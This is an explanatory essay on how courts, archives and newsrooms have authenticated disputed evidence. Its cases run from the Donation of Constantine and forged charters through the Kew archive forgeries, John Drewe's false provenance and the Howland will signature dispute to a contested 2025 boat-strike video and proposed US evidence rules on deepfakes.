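# How courts, archives and newsrooms dealt with forged and altered evidence, and what carries over to synthetic media

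## How courts, archives and newsrooms decide that something is genuine

Authentication means showing that an item is what the person offering it says it is. People have forged or altered charters, signatures, photographs, tapes and computer files, but courts, archives and newsrooms kept relying on them, and each developed its own ways of sorting the genuine from the fake. A court has to settle one dispute between two parties, an archive keeps records for readers who may come a century later, and a newsroom has to decide what to publish by the evening. The problem has become pressing again because of synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that people make or alter with AI, often in seconds and with no special skill.

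### A disputed video

On 2 September 2025 President Donald Trump posted a video on his social network, Truth Social, that appeared to show a speedboat exploding and burning at sea, seen from overhead. Trump said that US forces had killed 11 members of a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, on a boat carrying drugs. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was made with AI. Reuters found no evidence of tampering in its initial checks, which included a manipulation detection tool, and continued to review the footage (*US military kills 11 people in strike on alleged drug boat*, 2025).

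NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* describes the reason Ñáñez gave. The minister posted an apparent conversation with Google's chatbot, Gemini, containing the answer that the clip was "highly likely" to have come from an AI system. That answer was wrong. In December 2025 Admiral Frank Bradley, who had commanded part of the operation, showed members of Congress a longer recording of it, and they described a real strike afterwards.

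A judge would first ask who is offering the posted clip and what they claim it is. "This is the video the president posted on 2 September" is a modest claim that anyone who saw the post could support. "This is a recording of the strike" would need evidence connecting the footage with the event. "This is a recording of the whole operation" would fail. The judge then decides whether there is enough evidence for a jury to accept the claim, and the jury decides whether to accept it.

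An archivist would want the file, as close to the source as possible, and records showing which aircraft or system made the recording, who cut it and on whose instructions, and which office holds the longer version. The cut clip is also worth keeping because it is an authentic record of what the president published that day, provided the catalogue describes it only as that.

A picture editor has a few hours to decide whether an image is genuine. Reuters distributed a still from the video of Trump's drug boat strike with a caption that named Trump's account as the source, labelled the image as third-party material and gave the result of the checks so far. Raw Story's *Insiders make bombshell claim video of Trump's deadly drug boat strike* reproduces the caption. Unlike a jury giving a verdict, an editor can publish while stating the doubt and change the caption the next day.

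### Authentic, accurate, true

People who argue about a clip like this tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether the clip is authentic, meaning that it comes from where its presenter says it does. The second is whether it is accurate, meaning that it shows what happened without distortion or misleading gaps. The third is whether the claims people make with it are true.

The boat video is authentic footage of the strike, but it is much less accurate as an account of what happened. The Intercept's *Video of U.S. Military Killing Boat Strike Survivors Is Horrifying, Lawmakers Reveal* (2025) reported that the posted clip had been edited and showed the first explosion but not a second strike that killed two survivors in the wreckage. Officials who saw the longer version also found it far clearer and more zoomed-in than the grainy public clip, according to a news report reposted by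 Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Two sources told CBS News, for *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack*, that the survivors had been waving overhead, which viewers of the public clip could not have known. One of the sources read the waving as either a call for help or an attempt to ward off another strike.

Proving that the aerial video of the exploding boat is genuine does not support the claim that the people on it belonged to a gang, because an aerial view cannot establish gang membership. That claim rests on intelligence the Pentagon says it has.

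Courts treat the truth of a statement and the authenticity of the item that contains it as separate questions, mainly through the rule against hearsay. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010), a history of photographs as legal evidence, defines hearsay as an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Nobody can cross-examine such a statement, so courts exclude it unless an exception applies. A party could object to the words of Trump's post as hearsay even if both sides agreed that the pictures were real.

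Accuracy is harder to separate from authenticity. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows an item to be authenticated with evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result", which makes accuracy part of authenticity. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the law professor who serves as reporter to the federal rules committee conceded in an October 2025 memo that the wording conflates the two. The professor still advised the committee against considering repeal, out of concern that it would disrupt how courts authenticate simple machine-generated records.

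### Three routes to authenticity

There are broadly three ways to show that an item is authentic, and real cases often mix them.

A person can vouch for an item. The US *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) give testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item as their first example. They also accept someone who recognises a voice, or who knew a friend's handwriting before the lawsuit. In the boat case, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian relayed reporting by the Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo, whose journalists found relatives and neighbours in San Juan de Unare, in the state of Sucre, who confirmed the deaths of 11 men. These people could vouch for the event but not for the footage, which none of them had made. This is a common weakness of relying on witnesses, because an honest witness may know less about the item than about what it depicts.

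Experts can also examine the item itself. A handwriting expert compares a disputed signature with a known one. In diplomatics, scholars study the form, materials and making of old documents. Reuters and Ñáñez both examined the boat video and reached opposite conclusions. Reuters was right, but its failure to find signs of manipulation was weak evidence at the time. The agency named no tool and gave no error rate, and a program that looks for signs of editing may find none in a video generated entirely by a machine. The minister's evidence was weaker still because it came from a general-purpose chatbot, which can give a confident opinion about a video without any tested ability to tell whether it is genuine.

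The remaining method is to document how the item was created and who has kept it since. This record is called provenance. Its strictest form is the chain of custody, the documented sequence of people or systems that held the item. A police officer who seizes a phone seals it in a numbered bag and signs for it, then the evidence clerk signs, then the laboratory. If a signature is missing, there is a period when nobody is recorded as holding the phone and someone might have swapped or altered it.

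Many of the examples in the federal rules combine routes to authentication. A document qualifies as "ancient" if it is at least 20 years old, its condition raises no suspicion, and it was in a place where a genuine document of that sort would probably be. The treatise section *§ 27.02 Photographs* describes two ways to authenticate a photograph. A witness may adopt the picture as part of her own testimony (pictorial testimony), or a party may prove that the process that produced it is reliable (the silent witness theory).

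### Hash values and digital signatures

A hash value does for a computer file what a sealed bag does for physical evidence. It is a short number that a program computes from the file, and in practice it changes if the file changes at all. Suppose a technician copies a video from a phone, runs a standard hashing program on the copy, and writes down the result. A year later, anyone can run the same program again. If the whole hash matches, the file is the same, bit for bit. If somebody has cut even one frame, the new hash will look nothing like the old one. Federal Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify copied data in writing, based on "a process of digital identification", which is usually a comparison of hash values.

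A matching hash value shows only that the video hasn't changed since the technician copied it, so a video that was already fake by then will still match in court. It is also easy to mistake a genuine video for an altered one, because a website that compresses uploads will change the video's hash value without altering anything a viewer would notice.

A digital signature is a code showing that a named signer, the holder of a particular secret key, approved a particular file. The signer's software computes the file's hash value and uses the secret key to produce the code. The reader's software then checks the code against a matching public key, which anyone may have. The published file of the federal rules carries such a signature, dated 1 February 2025, in which the Government Publishing Office attests that nobody has altered the document since the office issued it. Changing even one comma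 in Rule 901 would make the check fail. However, a signature doesn't show that the document's contents are correct, and it is reliable only if the key has stayed secret.

### What a US court requires

In federal court, Rule 901(a) requires the proponent, the party offering an item, to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 902, some items need no outside evidence of authenticity to be admitted, including sealed and signed public documents and printed matter that purports to be a newspaper.

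The quoted phrase sets a low standard, and it also appears in Rule 104(b), which covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, traces its meaning to the Supreme Court's decision in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Under that standard, the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not, even if the judge does not believe it. Most other questions of admissibility fall under Rule 104(a), which sets a higher standard. *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) requires the judge to be personally persuaded that the fact is more likely than not.

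Suppose a judge puts the chance that a video is genuine at 40 per cent, but thinks reasonable jurors could put it at 60. The jury would see the video under the Rule 104(b) standard but not under Rule 104(a).

The text of Rule 104(a) does not state the higher standard, and Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, reports that the omission has caused problems. A proposed amendment would add the standard with the exception "unless otherwise provided in these rules", which should leave the lower standard in Rule 901(a) unchanged. The proposal is open for public comment until 15 February 2027, according to the U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

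The judge decides whether an item is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. The jury then decides how much weight to give it, and Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to present evidence on that question. The opponent, the party challenging the item, can therefore keep disputing it after the judge admits it. With the boat clip, an opponent might play the longer recording, if it could obtain a copy, and question the person who made the cut. A low standard for admission makes sense only if the opponent has the means to investigate and the jurors can follow the dispute.

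### Originals and copies

Courts also prefer originals. When a party wants to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph, Rule 1002 requires the original unless another rule or a statute allows something else. Lawyers often call this the best evidence rule, but it does not require anyone to bring the best proof available.

Any print from a negative counts as an original photograph, and any accurate printout counts as an original of electronic data. Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to admit the duplicate. Rule 1004 drops the requirement for an original in some cases, such as when the originals have been lost or destroyed and the party offering the evidence did not lose or destroy them in bad faith.

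The preference still matters when one side holds the only full version. The news division of POGO, a watchdog group, made a public-records demand for the complete boat footage, which the Defense Department refused, according to POGO's *Pentagon Refuses Legal Demand to Release Video*. In June 2026 the department also went to court in New York to defend, on national security grounds, its refusal to give *The New York Times* footage of several strikes, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm*. If somebody sued the government over the second strike, Rule 1004(c) might help. The court may accept other evidence of an original's content if the party resisting that evidence controls the original, has had notice that it will be an issue and fails to produce it. A lawmaker who watched the recording could perhaps then testify about what it showed,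 if no privilege prevented it.

### The archivist's different duty

Carter, writing for archivists in Canada, says that establishing and preserving the authenticity of records is at the core of much archival work but is not a primary issue for judges. The threshold in Canadian courts is similarly modest, and once an item meets it, any remaining doubts affect how much weight it is given.

Courts and archives differ because of what happens to a document after they accept it. When a judge admits a doubtful document, opposing counsel has every reason to attack it, and a jury will decide whether it is genuine. An archive has no opposing counsel, and a reader who finds a letter in the collection in 80 years' time will probably trust the catalogue's description. By then, everyone who could have vouched for the letter will be dead. The archivist therefore has to check that a record is genuine at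 the start, and has to keep evidence about it (who created it, in the course of what business, who transferred it) as carefully as the record itself.

### Accepting a fake and rejecting the genuine

Every method described so far can fail by accepting a fake or by rejecting something genuine, and making a given test stricter means it accepts fewer fakes but rejects more genuine items. The number of each error also depends on how common fakes are. If 20 of 1,000 videos are fake, a test that flags 90 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine videos catches 18 fakes and misses 2, but it also flags 49 genuine videos, so most of the videos it flags are genuine. If 200 of the 1,000 are fake, the same test catches 180 and wrongly flags 40, so most of the videos it flags are fake.

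Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, argues that people judging evidence start from a base rate of trust in each medium. That rate depends on how common forgery is, which depends partly on how hard the medium is to forge. Most of us accept a banknote without much thought but are warier of a witness in a lawsuit. The rates change with technology. Letterhead was once harder to fake than a handwritten note, until cheap colour printing reversed that.

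Whether it is worse to accept a fake or reject something genuine depends on the institution. Under Rule 901(a), courts accept that some fakes will be admitted because a trial offers later chances to expose them. A newsroom that runs a fake can correct it, with some damage to its reputation, while one that holds back genuine footage helps whoever wanted it ignored. An archive that turns away a genuine record may lose it for good.

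The federal committee's draft note on deepfakes, set out in Furman's report, covers both errors. A witness with real knowledge of an event may sincerely vouch for a fake of it. Jurors who hear enough about fakes may stop trusting any evidence, which gives anyone with a reason to deny a genuine recording an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The note accompanies a draft Rule 901(c), which would apply the higher Rule 104(a) standard once an opponent has produced actual evidence of AI fabrication. By November 2026, however, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

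## Forged charters and the rise of archival custody

An early medieval monastery might farm a valley for two hundred years without a charter, the written grant of land or rights that a king or lord issued. When a bishop or royal officer later demanded written proof, the monks could forge it. They could write, had parchment, and kept older charters to copy from, and few readers had seen enough genuine charters to notice a mistake. Many forgers probably believed they were only writing down a right their monastery already had.

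### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is the most famous forgery of the period. In it, the Roman emperor Constantine describes how Pope Sylvester baptised him and cured him of leprosy, and grants Sylvester and all later popes Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Christopher Coleman, introducing his translation of *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922), thinks someone in the papal chancery most probably wrote it between 757 and 767. The popes were then breaking away from the emperor in Constantinople, and the document gave them a legal title to powers they had already begun to use. At least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth.

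Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, wrote his exposure of the Donation of Constantine in 1440. He had a political reason to discredit it, because he was then secretary to Alfonso, king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was competing with Pope Eugenius IV for Italian territory. Valla wrote it as a speech for the prosecution and called the forger a blockhead and an ass. But many of his arguments rest on histories, coins and rules of grammar that a hostile reader could check.

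Valla asked what other evidence there should be if Constantine had really given away the West. New governors should have replaced the old ones, and somebody should later have driven the popes out, yet no historian names any of these people. Eutropius, who had seen Constantine, wrote that the emperor Jovian's surrender of land to Persia a generation later was the first time Rome had given up territory. He could hardly have written that if Constantine had given away half the empire. Valla also owned gold coins that Constantine had issued after becoming a Christian, but nobody had reported a coin issued by a pope of that time.

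The wording also exposed the forgery. The forger has Constantine consult his "satraps", who were Persian governors and don't belong in a Roman decree. He lists Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, but later has Constantine announce a plan to build it. He describes the imperial diadem as a crown of gold and gems, when it was a band of cloth. He writes *decernimus quod uti debeant* ("we decree that they should use") where correct Latin would be *decernimus ut utantur*, and Valla remarks that uneducated people of his own day made the same mistake.

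Valla also questioned where the text had come from. Its defenders cited Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard medieval collection of church law. Valla answered that the oldest copies of the *Decretum* did not contain the Donation and that somebody had added it later. The passage named a life of St Sylvester as its source, but almost every cathedral had that book and nobody had ever read the grant in it. The Donation ends with Constantine placing the signed page on the body of St Peter. If the page went into the tomb, Valla asked, "Whence then the copy?"

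In *The Donation of Constantine*, Roger Pearse (2001), who writes about ancient texts as an amateur, reviews these arguments and finds their core sound. One fails because Valla relied on a forged quotation from an earlier pope. Others are weak on their own. The missing governors are an argument from silence, and a copyist could have introduced the satraps by mistake. The gold diadem is harder to explain away, as is the promise to make the clergy consuls, since Rome had only two consuls at a time. The word "satraps" also helps date the forgery, because people in Rome began calling high officials satraps in the mid-eighth century. Historians are still working on the word, and *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (Fried, 2007) includes a separate study of it by Wolfram Brandes.

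The exposure had little effect for a long time. Nicholas of Cusa, a churchman, had made part of the case about seven years before Valla, and nobody printed Valla's treatise until 1517. Coleman says the treatise settled the question for the world at large, and that anger at the forgery, including Martin Luther's, helped drive the revolt against Rome. Proving the document false therefore reduced trust in the papacy, but nobody recorded whether it changed people's confidence in other old documents.

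### Mabillon's comparison of many charters

Valla could check the Donation against the histories, inscriptions and coins left from Constantine's reign. But if a seventh-century king gave an abbey a mill, the charter may be the only record of the gift. Scholars needed a way to judge such a charter from its own features, and the French Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon supplied one in *De re diplomatica* (1681), which gave diplomatics its name.

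Mabillon was responding to Daniel Papebroch, a Jesuit scholar in Antwerp who in 1675 had cast doubt on the oldest royal charters in Benedictine houses, including those of the abbey of Saint-Denis near Paris. Mabillon collected charters from many archives and worked out what the clerks of each period and office normally did. He compared the writing material, the script, the king's titles, the set phrases that open and close a grant, the seal, and the form of the date. He also printed engraved facsimiles so that readers could make the comparison themselves.

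Suppose an abbey produces a charter in which a Frankish king of the 650s gives the abbey a forest. Royal clerks of that time wrote on papyrus and counted years from the start of the king's reign. This charter is on parchment, is dated from the birth of Christ, and is in a script that matches dated charters from the ninth century. Any one of these features could have an innocent explanation, because a monk might have copied a decaying original two centuries later. Mabillon therefore insisted on judging all the features together. A charter with ninth-century script and seventh-century phrasing is probably an honest copy of a lost original. If the phrasing and dating are also from the ninth century, somebody probably forged it then.

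Papebroch wrote to Mabillon that he was persuaded, which is better evidence for the method than any praise from fellow Benedictines. Another Jesuit, Barthélemy Germon, objected in 1703 that Mabillon could not prove his model charters were genuine, so the comparison might only show that one forgery resembled another. This objection is serious when all the models come from one abbey, but much less serious when charters from distant archives share small habits of phrasing, since forgers in each place would have had to invent the same habits independently.

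Mabillon's method required years of travel, access to archives whose owners had reasons to refuse it, and a trained eye that few people had. Forgers could also read his book and learn what examiners looked for.

### Jenkinson and the unbroken line of custody

By the twentieth century, government departments were producing far more paper than anyone could examine sheet by sheet, and a typed memo gives an examiner fewer features to check than a sealed charter. Hilary Jenkinson, an archivist at the Public Record Office in London, emphasized custody instead in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He defined archives as documents that people drew up or used in the course of official business and then kept for their own reference, in their own custody or that of their legitimate successors.

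The argument depends on motive and opportunity. A clerk who filed a letter about coal supplies in 1917 was trying to get coal delivered, not to persuade a historian. If the ministry kept the file in its registry and then sent it straight to the record office, nobody with a reason to alter the letter had the chance. The archivist has to show an unbroken line of responsible custodians. If the same letter turns up in an attic in 1960, it may be genuine, but the line is broken and somebody will have to examine it.

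This reverses the usual burden of proof. A reader may treat a paper from an official file as genuine, and anyone who disagrees has to find a gap in the custody or a fault in the paper. The American rule on ancient documents rests partly on the same idea. Custody costs little per document, so it suits millions of files. But it works only if the custodians are honest and nobody else can slip anything into the files they hold.

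### Identity and integrity in digital records

Computers made both methods harder to apply. A word-processed letter has no ink, parchment or wax, and an archive cannot just put it on a shelf, because the software that opens it goes out of use and staff must convert the file to newer formats. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, adapted diplomatics to modern records in a series of articles beginning in 1989. She then directed InterPARES, an international research project launched in 1999 to work out how archives could keep digital records authentic.

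InterPARES divides authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the facts that distinguish it from every other record, such as who wrote and received it, when, what it concerns, and which other records it belongs with. A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in every respect that matters for its purpose.

Suppose a 1998 email approves repairs to a bridge, and in 2015 an archive converts it to a new format, changing almost every bit of the file. If the names, date, text, attachment and link to the bridge's other papers survive, the email keeps its identity and integrity. If the conversion drops an attachment that sets the weight limit, the email loses its integrity, even if the remaining text looks perfect. The archive therefore has to document each conversion, including who did it and what changed, which adds a history of changes to Jenkinson's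 line of custody.

### Hash checks and the ARCHANGEL trials

Between conversions, archives use hash values to check that files have not changed. Staff store a hash for each file when it arrives, and a program recomputes the hashes on a schedule. If one no longer matches, staff replace the damaged file from another copy. The routine is inexpensive and catches damage from failing disks and careless edits. It does not detect tampering by someone who can change both the file and its stored hash, such as a dishonest administrator or a government that controls its own archive.

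ARCHANGEL, a project involving the University of Surrey, the UK National Archives and the Open Data Institute, tried to close that gap. *ARCHANGEL* (Collomosse, Bui and colleagues, 2018) proposes that archives in several countries keep the hash values in a shared blockchain. Every participating archive holds a copy of this ledger, and each new block of entries includes a hash of the earlier ones so that nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. For example, an archive might receive evidence from a public inquiry that must stay closed for most of a century. It would lodge a hash value for each document on the day it arrived. When the papers opened, any reader could compute the value again and compare the two without having to trust the archive.

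The 2018 prototype ran on a public test network. Thirteen specialists from government, legal and university collections tried it for an hour and then discussed it. They liked the idea of proving that records had not changed, but noted that the UK had no case law on verifying digital documents from archives and that the public would need persuading to trust a blockchain. Collomosse and colleagues acknowledge that this was workshop feedback and that no archive was yet using the system in practice. Nobody measured whether it made readers trust an archive more.

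Video needs a different kind of hash because archives convert old video to keep it playable, and each conversion completely changes an ordinary hash. In *ARCHANGEL*, Bui, Cooper and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to compute hashes from the pictures and sound. These hashes are meant to change when somebody tampers with the content but stay the same when an archive only changes the encoding. The national archives of the UK, Estonia and Norway took part in a trial. Such a hash has to tolerate small differences, so its designers must decide how large a cut or alteration can go undetected. The archive also has to preserve the network, because nobody could recompute the hash without it.

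Like any hash check, ARCHANGEL cannot tell whether a document was genuine when it arrived.

### Forged wartime papers at Kew

The UK National Archives succeeded Jenkinson's Public Record Office. In *Himmler's Secret War* (2005), Martin Allen used papers from the National Archives to claim that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on Winston Churchill's orders. The accepted account is that Himmler killed himself in British custody.

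According to The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*, a historian of the war had already written to the archive in October 2004 to question the papers, but a limited examination reached no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a journalist at the *Daily Telegraph*, also raised doubts. His newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five documents under the archive's supervision, and all five were forgeries. Investigators then checked the references in Allen's three books and found 24 more forgeries.

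The forgeries were poor. Lewis, in *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, describes laser-printed letterheads, pencil under the ink of the signatures, and only four typewriters for all 29 documents. In one letter dated 1943, the British envoy to Sweden, Victor Mallet, calls himself an ambassador, a rank he did not hold, according to an extract from Fenton's later account in History News Network's *Martin Allen*. Constantine's satraps are the same kind of mistake, a title that does not fit the person or period. An archive specialist also told the police that the papers had little or no connection to the contents of the files they were in, a mismatch that a check of identity in the InterPARES sense would detect.

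People had believed the papers because they were in official custody, but investigators exposed them by examining the materials, typing and forms of address, much as Mabillon would have done. The investigators judged six of the 29 by their resemblance to the rest, without sending them to a laboratory.

Allen denied any involvement. He was apparently the only reader to have ordered all 12 files, but he told the police that he had read every file that might touch on his subjects and so was bound to be the one who found the forgeries. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the Crown Prosecution Service said that it had enough evidence to prosecute but that doing so would not be in the public interest because of the suspect's ill health. No court has decided who planted the papers.

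Allen suggested that someone had replaced the genuine documents with clumsy copies after he read them, to discredit him. This is unlikely, but a list of the pages in each file, made before he ordered the file, could have settled the question at once. The published accounts of the investigation mention no such list.

Until 2005, the National Archives at Kew aimed all its precautions at stopping people from taking documents out, according to a *Telegraph* report excerpted in History News Network's *British police start inquiry into archives forgery*. The security writer Bruce Schneier remarked in *Forged Documents in National Archives Change History* (2005) that adding forgeries could have much worse effects than removing documents. A few years earlier, the trade magazine Professional Security had described staff patrolling the desks and watching cameras, while readers could bring in up to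 ten sheets of paper for notes.

Lewis reports that by 2008 the archive had introduced regular patrols and new cameras in the reading rooms, but there were already patrols and cameras there around 2000, so it is hard to say how much this changed. Since April 2025 all visitors have also had to go through bag checks, though The National Archives cites only general security as the reason in its notice. The clearest change came in 2007, when staff moved the forgeries from their files to a separate catalogue series, RW 4, with the legal status "non record material".

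A reader of Schneier's blog suggested weighing each file before and after use, as a crude hash for paper. Checks like this take a lot of staff time at scale. Kew delivered about 550,000 items to readers in 1999–2000. If staff spent two minutes counting the pages of each returned item, the work would take more than 18,000 hours a year, or ten to eleven full-time jobs. The staff would still miss a reader who swapped one sheet for another.

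The total of 29 is also a poor guide to how many forgeries the archive holds, because investigators found them by following one author's footnotes. A planted paper that nobody has cited would still be in its file. The National Archives' catalogue states that, as far as anyone can establish, no such case had come up before 2005. But it bases this on the lack of an entry for forgeries in the index to an official history that stops at 1958.

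### John Drewe's false provenance

John Drewe used archives to sell paintings. From the mid-1980s he sold works that an accomplice, John Myatt, had painted in the manner of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) reports that Drewe commissioned over 200, of which investigators have recovered only about 70. Myatt worked in household paint and the pictures were not very good, so Drewe put his effort into their provenance.

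Beth Houghton, who was head of the Tate's library and archive, describes Drewe's methods in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (2003). He would ask an archive for a photocopy of a dealer's letterhead, add a bill of sale on an old typewriter, and photocopy the result, sometimes with the archive's own stamp on it. Later he began planting material in the collections themselves. He got a photograph of a fake Giacometti into the Tate's album of works handled by the Hanover Gallery. He also replaced at least two exhibition catalogues at the Tate and one at the National Art Library, part of the V&A, with versions that included his paintings. The Art Newspaper (1999) lists a fake O'Hana Gallery catalogue, which illustrated one of the supposed Giacomettis, among his major coups.

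That catalogue would have proved very little if Drewe had shown it to a dealer from his own briefcase, but a dealer who found it in a national library would assume it had been there since the 1950s. People tend to trust whatever they find in a trusted repository, even if nobody on the staff has examined it. One Nicholson expert doubted a painting until he saw the paperwork and decided he must be mistaken. Valla had seen the same effect in Rome, where candles burned constantly around a Bible supposedly in St Jerome's handwriting. When he inspected it, he found that an inexperienced scribe had written it on the orders of a king.

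The Tate's archivist, Jennifer Booth, became suspicious when dealers asked her to confirm that their papers were copies of originals in her collection, and she could not find the originals. At first she thought they had probably been misfiled or stolen, but then she began to suspect that they had never existed. Nobody acted on her reports because nothing concrete connected Drewe with the forgeries. Booth recalls in *Dr Drewe* (2003) that her boss called her paranoid.

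Solid proof came from a second copy of one of the catalogues Drewe had swapped, which the National Art Library owned without his knowledge. The genuine copy lists one Giacometti and has no pictures, while the forgery lists three and illustrates one. ARCHANGEL uses the same principle by keeping a second record where a forger cannot reach it. In 1999 a court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison.

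The one firm rule Houghton drew from the case was that donors must get no special access. Drewe had given the Tate £20,000 towards cataloguing, which improved his standing and his chances of seeing the records he wanted. On most other matters she could only ask questions, such as how far a library can check its readers' identities and whether it is practical to verify rare items as they arrive. She was baffled by how Drewe had got a photograph into a bound album while a member of staff sat a few feet away from at most five readers. That is a reason to be cautious about how much the extra patrols at Kew can achieve.

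The V&A now records the planted O'Hana catalogue as a forgery made by or for Drewe. Its conservators would normally replace rusty staples and clean off dirt, but they have left Drewe's forged catalogues as they are. Drewe rusted the staples to make the catalogues look old, and the dirt is police fingerprint powder.

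## Forged signatures and the handwriting expert

Archives can control who handles their papers, but most signed documents are kept in desks, banks and lawyers' offices. Anyone with a specimen of a signature and some patience can try to copy it, and in the nineteenth century more and more people were signing cheques, wills and promissory notes. The law had long required witnesses to watch the signing of a few important papers, such as wills. For other documents, and for wills whose witnesses had died, courts needed another way to decide who had signed.

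### Why courts restricted comparison

In the early nineteenth century, English judges mostly refused to let a disputed signature be compared with genuine ones. They relied instead on a recognition witness, who swore to knowing the person's handwriting from having seen them write or exchanged letters with them. Having seen them write once, twenty years earlier, was enough. Jurors could compare the disputed writing only with papers that were already in evidence for another reason. A clerk who had once watched a merchant sign his name could therefore vouch for a signature, but the other side could not show the jury hundreds of pages of the merchant's diary, even if the handwriting in it was completely different.

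Judges kept the rule because any sample might itself be a forgery, so a trial about one signature could turn into a trial about twenty. Each side would also pick the samples that suited it, and many jurors could not read. Judges were also unsure about specialists. In 1792 Lord Kenyon heard two postal inspectors whose job was to check MPs' signatures on free mail, but a year later he refused to hear the same kind of witness. When the question came before the Court of King's Bench in 1836, the four judges split evenly and the evidence stayed out.

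Parliament changed the rule for civil cases in the Common Law Procedure Act of 1854. Witnesses could now compare a disputed writing with any other writing "proved to the satisfaction of the judge to be genuine". An act of 1865 did the same for criminal trials. Neither act mentioned experts, but judges soon read "witnesses" to include people who compared handwriting for a living. Massachusetts had accepted such testimony since 1836, but other American states refused it for decades. Congress allowed comparison in federal courts in 1913, and by 1925 all but five American jurisdictions admitted handwriting experts.

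The English statutes required the party offering a handwriting sample to persuade the judge that it was genuine. The Federal Rules of Evidence later dropped this safeguard, so a sample in an American federal court now has to meet only the low standard of Rule 104(b).

None of these reforms was based on measurements of how often the experts were right. Some judges admitted expert testimony only because they thought it could hardly be less reliable than that of a clerk who had seen one signature. New York's highest court complained in 1903 that equally honest and able experts kept reaching opposite conclusions, always in favour of the side that had called them.

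### The Howland will

Sylvia Ann Howland, of a whaling family in New Bedford, Massachusetts, died in 1865 and left about $2 million. Her will put roughly half of it in trust for her niece, Hetty Robinson, who wanted all of it. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)*, Robinson produced an earlier will that left her the whole estate, with an extra page revoking all other wills, earlier or later. Robinson had written the page herself, and it bore what looked like her aunt's signature. She then sued the executor, Thomas Mandell, to enforce an agreement that she said the two women had made about their wills.

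Mandell accepted that the signature on the earlier will was genuine, but claimed somebody had traced it onto the extra page. His witnesses, who included bankers and engravers, said the two signatures were identical. Nobody signs their name exactly the same way twice, so a perfect match suggests tracing, whereas a freehand forgery usually differs too much from the real signature. Robinson's experts included the anatomist Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr., who examined the signature under a microscope and found no sign of forgery.

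Mandell's lawyers also called Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, who tried to calculate how unlikely such a match was. His son Charles, later a well-known philosopher, laid photographs of 42 genuine Howland signatures over one another in all 861 possible pairs and counted how many of the 30 downstrokes coincided in each pair. He found 5,325 matches in 25,830 comparisons, or about one in five, whereas all 30 downstrokes matched in the disputed pair.

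Benjamin Peirce then treated each downstroke as a separate event with a one-in-five chance of matching, and multiplied one-fifth by itself 30 times. He told the court that two genuine signatures would match this well only once in 2,666 million million million times, and that "so vast an improbability is practically an impossibility." Five to the power of 30 is about 931 million million million, but the slip makes no practical difference.

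Multiplying the chances in this way is valid only if the strokes are independent, as coin tosses are, so that a match on one stroke makes a match on the next no more likely. But a signature is one continuous movement. If Howland signed two pages at the same desk with the same pen, the signatures would probably be similar in size and slant, and if the first ten strokes lined up, the next ten would be more likely to line up too. The statisticians Paul Meier and Sandy Zabell made this objection in a 1980 paper, according to the magazine Significance.

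Charles's own count supports the objection. If the strokes were independent, only three or four of the 861 pairs should have matched on 13 or more strokes, but he found 20. Close matches were several times more common than his father's formula predicted, and the formula gets worse as the number of matching strokes rises. If each stroke had a one-in-two chance of matching, for example, a complete match would happen about once in a billion times, which is more than two trillion times as likely as his father told the court. Tracing is probably still the best explanation for the match, but the father's figure is worthless as a measure of how sure anyone should be.

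The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts called the questions about handwriting "highly important" but never decided whether the signature was a forgery. Robinson had to prove the agreement, and a Massachusetts rule on witnesses, which the federal court had to follow, barred her from testifying about her dealings with her dead aunt. The court found that the remaining evidence did not show a contract. Howland had once said she had promised not to make a will without telling Robinson, but she had added that Robinson "gave me no peace till I did". The two wills did not prove an agreement either, since the women had signed them at different times and Robinson's left her aunt nothing.

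### Albert Osborn's method

Albert Osborn taught penmanship at a business college in Rochester, New York, when typewriters were beginning to replace professional copyists. He turned instead to examining disputed documents, and in 1910 he published *Questioned Documents*, which examiners still cited at the end of the century.

An examiner following Osborn first collects plenty of undisputed writing, preferably of the same kind and from about the same date as the disputed item, to see how much the writer naturally varies. The examiner then separates features that thousands of people learned from the same school copybook from more personal habits, such as joining two letters in an odd way or lifting the pen at a particular place. The examiner also studies the quality of the line. A person signing normally writes quickly and without thinking, while a forger who draws the name slowly may leave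 a tremor, blunt ends or small repairs that show up under magnification. Finally, the examiner decides whether natural variation could explain the differences between the disputed and undisputed writing.

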